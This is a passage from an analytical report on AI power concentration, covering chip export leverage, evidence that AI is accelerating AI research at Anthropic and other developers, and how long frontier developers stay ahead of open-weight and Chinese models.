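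The American controls restrict machines that China cannot yet make in quantity. The AI part of the Chinese draft mostly restricts knowledge, and it gives China leverage only where foreigners have no equivalent. China's physical exports are a better source of pressure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that the United States may soon depend on China for the older chips used in many electronic devices.

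### Whether today's chips could be enough

A developer whose software improved fast enough might not need new chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the 1,000-fold software gain in the bumpy scenario equals about seven and a half years of hardware growth. A developer that made the gain in a few months could do without its chip suppliers for some time.

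Defenders of the scarce-inputs view can answer that better software makes every chip more valuable, including a rival's. Once two developers have the same software, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI workers. If the world's total stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that can't buy more keeps only two-fifths of its original share after one year and about a sixth after two. Its experiments may also need more computing power as research advances.

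Leading developers' computing power has also been growing faster than the chip supply, which cannot continue for long. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share of 10 to 15 per cent would reach 100 per cent in four to five years. Epoch AI expects that as the top laboratories take up more of the world's supply, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes.

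So the objection holds while one developer has much better software than everyone else, and fails once the software spreads or stops improving. In a large software explosion, the lead could last long enough to decide who gains power.

### The cost of cutting off a customer

Supplier countries may find their position too damaging to use. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output, partly by cutting off access to chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies responded to a Chinese attempt to take control of the island and generally found no good short-term options. Smaller steps also have drawbacks. Chinese companies have warned their regulators that tighter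 controls could slow innovation and limit the use of their AI abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

Suppliers can exert pressure without stopping all trade. After the United States restricted chip sales, China cut off rare earths and magnets, which many American manufacturers need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart the shipments. This is one official's explanation of a decision that also suited Nvidia, but if he was right, China regained access to very expensive chips by withholding cheap materials.

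A seller also loses less by refusing a buyer during a shortage. When demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a company that cannot sell to China can sell the same chips elsewhere. Refusing to sell rarely harms both sides equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips, and RAND's researchers argue that the countries best able to withstand such a disruption have the advantage.

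The objection is therefore convincing about a complete cut-off, which would hurt nearly everyone, but much less convincing about withholding one product from one customer. Withholding a product tends to lose force with use because it gives the customer a reason to find another supplier, though Huawei's difficulty with memory suggests that this can take many years. In RAND's model of economic leads, described earlier, denying chips and other inputs also worked much less well against a leader whose technology improved itself.

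### Owners and their governments

A company that owns or makes chips may have to obey its government. Nvidia wanted to sell far more chips to China than the US government allowed. President Trump went further on 20 November, saying the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promising penalties for companies that built them. He gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials.

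Companies also influence these decisions. Nvidia strongly opposed a Biden administration rule that would have required licences for AI chips across much of the world. The Trump administration announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. AsiaOne reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, called Nvidia a key driver of the argument for selling to China. Officials also disagreed over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip diversion. The Treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist it and the Commerce Department had not.

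If a government overrules the owner of a scarce input, the power that comes from the input goes to the government instead of the company. The American government has legal authority over the companies that own most of the world's AI chips, and over most of the places where those chips are. It has no such authority over ASML's headquarters in the Netherlands or TSMC's main factories in Taiwan, so it would need other governments to cooperate to keep the supply of new chips growing.

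## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The four views differ on five questions of fact:

1. Is AI already speeding up AI research, and could the speed-up feed on itself? A fast takeoff requires both.
2. How long do other developers take to catch up with the leader? If they need only weeks, a leader has little time to use its advantage.
3. Which fields does advanced AI reach first, and who gets access to it there? A lead in hacking gives more leverage than an equal lead in customer service.
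4. How quickly do firms and countries put AI to use? In RAND's model, wide use is one of the things that make a lead grow.
5. Can an actor with better AI turn it into power before others respond?

The speed of research affects most of the other answers, because a three-month lag leaves a follower further behind when the leader is improving faster.

### When progress feeds on itself

Researchers describe the feedback with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. More researchers find improvements faster, but they use up the easy ideas first, so later improvements tend to be harder to find.

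Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of this fraction must rise together, so each doubling of effort pays for λ/β doublings of software. That ratio is r.

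While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If E is proportional to A, then

growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, growth slows down as the software improves. If r is above 1, growth speeds up, and if r is exactly 1, it stays the same.

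Suppose that software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research, and that β is 1. The table shows the next nine doublings, which together make the software about 500 times as efficient.

| r | The second doubling takes | All nine doublings take | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.5 months | 8.9 years | 0.15 times |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | the same |
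| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 1.4 years | 12 times |

Progress continues when r is 0.7, but each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before, whereas each takes 24 per cent less time when r is 1.4. Doubling times cannot keep shrinking for ever, because r must drop below 1 as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do.

### How large r is

Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about whether this loop would run away. They estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies entirely above 1.

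Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged the three estimates and got an r of about 1.4. If r stayed there and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from having far more researchers. That jump could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens per research task on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues widen this to a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

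The estimates of r have several weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on having more chips. If so, the estimates of r are too high. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better training data.

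Other omissions would make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also count a better AI researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

An r above 1 therefore seems somewhat more likely than not. But the five-week figure requires r to stay near 1.4 through nine doublings, while research grows at rates far outside the range economists have tested the equation on.

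### What could slow automated research

Diminishing returns are already part of r. The equation leaves out four other obstacles, and evidence on all of them is thin.

The shortage of chips for experiments might persist no matter how good the software became. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a thousandth of the size of the largest training run. Better software makes the experiment and the training run more powerful by the same factor, so the experiment still needs the same share of the chips. AI researchers could then run no more experiments than the human team they replaced. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that suggests a software explosion is impossible under these conditions. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might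 find better ways to do it.

Data could also run short, because internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get round this by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. The same method suits AI research because an AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improved. A data shortage would therefore probably hold back AI's use in fields such as biology more than its use in AI research.

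Some tasks may resist automation. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and nothing can proceed without it, research can become at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is. In a July 2026 paper, Davidson and three economists found that growth could in theory still become explosive if automation spread quickly enough through both software and hardware research. But there is no data on which tasks will prove hardest to automate. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

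Finally, training a new model can take three months or more. In the example with an r of 1.4, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so a developer that trained every new model from scratch would be too slow to keep that pace. It could instead keep improving an existing model, or use more efficient software to reach the same capability with less training. Even if it did neither, training would delay progress far less than chip production does.

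### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

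The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

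Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also made it much harder to argue that capability jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could make this argument from the public models alone.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

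Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because these details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. The redactions weaken the 80 per cent figure more than the 1.9, because outsiders can compare the trend in scores with the public models but have almost no way to judge what caused it.

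Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave this estimate with less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, which it sets at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically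 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold already.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the growth, and compute still contributes the same amount, software must contribute three times as much as before for the total to double. If software used to provide two-thirds of the growth, it must contribute 2.5 times as much.

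Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling output with the same number of chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that tripling output takes four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than nine extra colleagues. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

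Thomas Kwa of METR reached a lower figure from different data. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has become faster, each researcher's total output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa then allowed for the computing power that research also needs, which lowers the overall speedup of research to about 1.8 times. By Cotra's reasoning, this would make capability grow 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's interval. AI code may be wordier than human code, and if it uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the estimated gain per researcher falls from 2.8 to about 2. But Kwa also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding, which is too pessimistic.

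A more fundamental challenge concerns the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for them to run experiments on. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With this formula, tripling progress takes more than seven times as much labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only three times as much if compute triples too. Allowing for growth in compute, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this estimate, because experiments use a separate part of the company's chips. Anthropic might have bought these chips because AI had made its researchers faster, in which case how to divide the credit between AI and the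 chips is partly an accounting choice. The distinction matters a great deal for the fast-takeoff view, because better software cannot increase the number of chips.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Newer models probably save developers time, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but the benefit has become hard to measure. In a later trial by METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent of surveyed developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most and probably underestimated the speedup.

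Anthropic staff surveyed in March reported a median productivity gain of four times. METR (2026), reviewing the company's use of an earlier staff survey, called the results weak evidence because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls it very unlikely that the models were as useful as having every employee work at four times the speed. METR's November result makes a large gain more believable than it was then, but it doesn't show that the staff's numbers are accurate.

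### Other measurements

AI progress had sped up once before, probably not because of automated research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. Three of the measures had accelerated, and a pair of straight lines described all three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

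The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR's figure has the same limitation because it also comes from well-specified tasks.

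Epoch AI dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes that change. The acceleration at Anthropic appears to be in addition to the earlier one.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development its model Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it may include work that nobody would have bothered to do before. In Davidson's 2023 model, automating 26 per cent of research tasks multiplies research output by about 1.4 to 2.5. That is well short of the tenfold gain Cotra has in mind, so if she is right, most of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

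In April, Anthropic said the speed-up was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite some signs of judgement as well. AI systems working alone have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. If such predictions are also accurate for large experiments, developers could skip some experiments that would have failed and get more from their chips.

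### A one-off speed-up or a runaway one

AI could make research much faster without starting a runaway process. If AI tripled what every researcher gets done and then stopped improving at research, progress would speed up, then gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. In a runaway process, each improvement raises the pace further, so each doubling takes less time than the last, even if the developer adds no chips or staff.

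METR's main figure compares the average pace in two periods, so it cannot distinguish a one-off speed-up from a runaway process. A single step up in October 2025 and a pace that has been rising ever since could both produce a ratio of 1.9. The size of the speed-up doesn't help much either. In the example with an r of 1.4, the pace roughly triples in the first year, which is only just above the top of METR's interval. The difference becomes obvious in the second year, because by month 17 the runaway process is 12 times as fast as at the start, while a one-off doubling leaves the pace at most twice as fast.

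Cotra suspects that the speedup is more than a one-time jump because ideas get harder to find, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. A doubled pace that has lasted for a year therefore suggests that AI's contribution has been growing. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

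But Anthropic's researchers have also had a growing supply of chips. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which by itself would raise the pace of research. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would have to accelerate without additional chips, and nobody has yet observed AI progress with a fixed supply. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, although newer systems are probably getting close. METR likewise found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, describes an AI that could design its own successor as a possibility, not something the company has achieved.

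As of late 2026, the evidence supports a lasting speed-up on tasks with clear answers, with AI as a major cause. It does not yet show a runaway process, but it is what we would expect to see shortly before one began, so it should make people who dismissed the possibility less confident.

### One company or all of them

A speed-up that all developers share does not widen anyone's lead. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate how much the company has accelerated since. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores would be the better guide to real progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic started behind the frontier and improved faster while it caught up.

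If the difference is real, it adds up quickly. Suppose two developers start level, and for a year one improves at 1.9 times the old pace and the other at 1.4 times. At the end of the year, the faster one leads by an amount of progress that would have taken six months at the old pace and would take the slower one a little over four months at its new pace. The gap between Anthropic and its rivals could be larger, because the 1.4 figure includes Anthropic's own models.

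A group of companies can also grow faster overall when no single company's growth speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Frontier capability could accelerate in the same way if a company whose models had always improved faster than its rivals' took the lead. Revenue also matters in itself because companies use it to buy chips.

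OpenAI and Google both describe AI as part of nearly all their technical work, so Anthropic is unlikely to be the only company that benefits. Neither has published an outside assessment like METR's, and Chan and colleagues describe companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. The available evidence cannot show whether Anthropic has accelerated more than its closest competitors. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions does suggest that it knows useful things they don't. If publishing those details would speed up other developers, at least part of any advantage comes from information, which Anthropic could lose through a leak or a departing employee.

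## How long a leader stays ahead of other developers

A leader whose advantage is information keeps that advantage until somebody else finds, buys or steals the same information. Researchers estimate how long this takes by comparing closed models, which a developer runs on its own servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most estimates since 2025 fall between three and ten months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so these comparisons also show roughly how far China is behind the United States.

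### Months behind and points behind

The gap in points is the difference between the current scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The lag in months is how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score.

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. In October 2025, it reported that they had been about three months and 7 points behind on average since January 2023. Its fuller calculation gives 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The gap has varied widely. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks.

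For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The increase from the earlier estimate is too small to mean much because that estimate had a wide interval.

The two 2026 figures do not seem to fit together. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

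and not four. Epoch AI's own example of an 8-point difference is the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the mismatch comes from a statistical rule. Because scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so many open-weight models that are probably weaker count as level. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The rest is unsurprising, because the frontier moves in jumps rather than by a steady 14 points a year.

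The estimated lag can change by months depending on whether models with close scores count as level. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google had passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, so on 28 May 2026 Kimi was a little over six months behind. But if Kimi counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the first model clearly ahead of it dates from 5 February, and the lag drops to under four months. Six months is the better estimate of how long before 28 May the leading models had reached the open-weight models' level.

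### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them private. On three sets of published mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so these tests barely distinguished the two models. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

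To combine the results, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI then rescaled capability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

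A wider 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open-weight models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public test questions, sometimes by accident. Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may set them up badly. Poor setup cannot explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproduced one of the developer's scores as a check.

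The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. It found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

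In cybersecurity, the lag was longer on longer tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the tests included far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

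Some reports give the gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which China's shortfall in performance averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year and fell to 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

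These percentages cannot be converted into months, and they can shrink simply because a test has a maximum score. If the leader improves from 90 to 98 out of 100 and the follower from 80 to 95, the shortfall drops from 11 to 3 per cent, even though the follower goes from making twice as many mistakes as the leader to two and a half times as many. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set to compare models from all years is a mistake.

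### What unreleased models hide

Public comparisons understate a leader's advantage when the leader withholds its best model. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading companies hold some models back for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

Followers also take time to release finished models, so the hidden part of the gap is the leader's delay minus the follower's. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add another month to the true gap.

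The usual measure also shows only how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which can differ greatly from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. The same analysis extended the trend for Chinese models as a whole and projected that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. These forecasts are based on only a few data points, but they suggest that catching up could take about twice as long as the usually quoted lag.

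### Gaps between companies and between countries

The leading American companies' models are much closer to each other than to the open-weight models. The table shows how the highest score of any released model on Epoch AI's index rose from August 2025 to April 2026.

| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
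| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

First place changed hands four times in under four months. The new leader was usually ahead by a point or less, which is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. Anthropic's best generally available model in April, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.2, which put it about two months behind.

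Anthropic then took the lead in November, when its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Among these companies, a lead in released models typically lasts weeks.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. scaling01 found the Chinese model Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. That is about a third of its lag on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. It did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

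The gap in points has probably grown since then. Fable 5.2's record is 14 points above the score of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, so the frontier gained as many points in five months as it previously gained in a year. Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developer in scaling01's analysis, was gaining about 16 points a year, or 7 in five months. If it continued at that pace, it fell about 7 points further behind. The true figure could differ by several points, because Epoch AI's scores for older models shift when new results come in. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months and cites export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on copying from American models.

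China has far more developers close to its own frontier than the United States does. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. That month it became one of the three most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter. The number of followers affects how long a lead lasts, because the leader has to stay ahead of whichever follower does best. A failed training run can set one Chinese company back by months and hardly change the gap between the two countries.

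### How followers catch up

A follower already knows that something can be done. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that models could be trained to reason step by step, its rivals knew the idea was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model about four months later. Followers can often learn the method from published research as well.

Researchers who change jobs bring their new employers knowledge that companies do not publish. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in 2026, less than two years after Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal to bring him back. Departing researchers cannot lawfully take code or documents, but they will remember which experiments failed, and that alone can save a new employer months.

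Followers can also learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, or has the stronger one grade its model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced such copying to Chinese companies. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, even though their developers had fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could heavy practice on public tests, or the analysis's focus on the two Chinese companies that had improved most. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying.

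Followers can do some of this catching up without training a new large model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a trained model particular skills. Z.ai released the two models about two months apart. A follower that already has a good base model can therefore respond to some advances much faster than it could train a new one.

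A thief who copied the leader's model would still lack the leader's staff, chips and next model, so the leader would immediately start to pull ahead again. But the gap might stay small if the thief could use the stolen model to automate its own research.

Old capabilities quickly become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the same score costs a little over two-fifths as much after four months and less than a fifth as much after eight. This makes it hard for a leader to charge for capabilities that were recently at the frontier, though it does not bring followers any closer to the current one. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

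Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Customers whose work needs only that level of capability have less reason to pay for a better model, which could weaken a leader that depends on sales to pay for chips.

Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier models from no more than a year earlier. Controls on large data centres can therefore delay access to a single copy of a model with a given capability by only about a year, though they delay anyone who needs a million copies for longer.

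### What slows followers down

Computing power matters less for catching up with the best models than for building them first. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eighty-sixth of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4. Grok 4 had come out six and a half months earlier and scored slightly lower. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every two months, as in the MIRI estimate mentioned earlier, that gap would explain only about a tenfold saving. Distillation may explain some of the rest, or xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. The figure for Grok 4 is also speculative.

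A follower with few chips still has to split them between experiments, training and serving customers. According to scaling01, the usual comparisons understate the American lead because they ignore how many copies of a model each country could run and how fast those copies would run.

A company can hide its methods more easily than it can hide the fact that they work. It can stop publishing and limit what each employee knows, but once it sells a model, competitors can see what the model does and train their own models on its answers. Keeping the model private prevents both. Public comparisons then leave out part of the gap between the company and its competitors, and that part is harder to close.

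Restricting access has not delayed other developers much so far. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could build complete software exploits by itself. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that this model could also build them by itself. The longer lag that Barry reports, six to seven months, is compatible with this because a follower can acquire an ability well before it matches the leader's skill.

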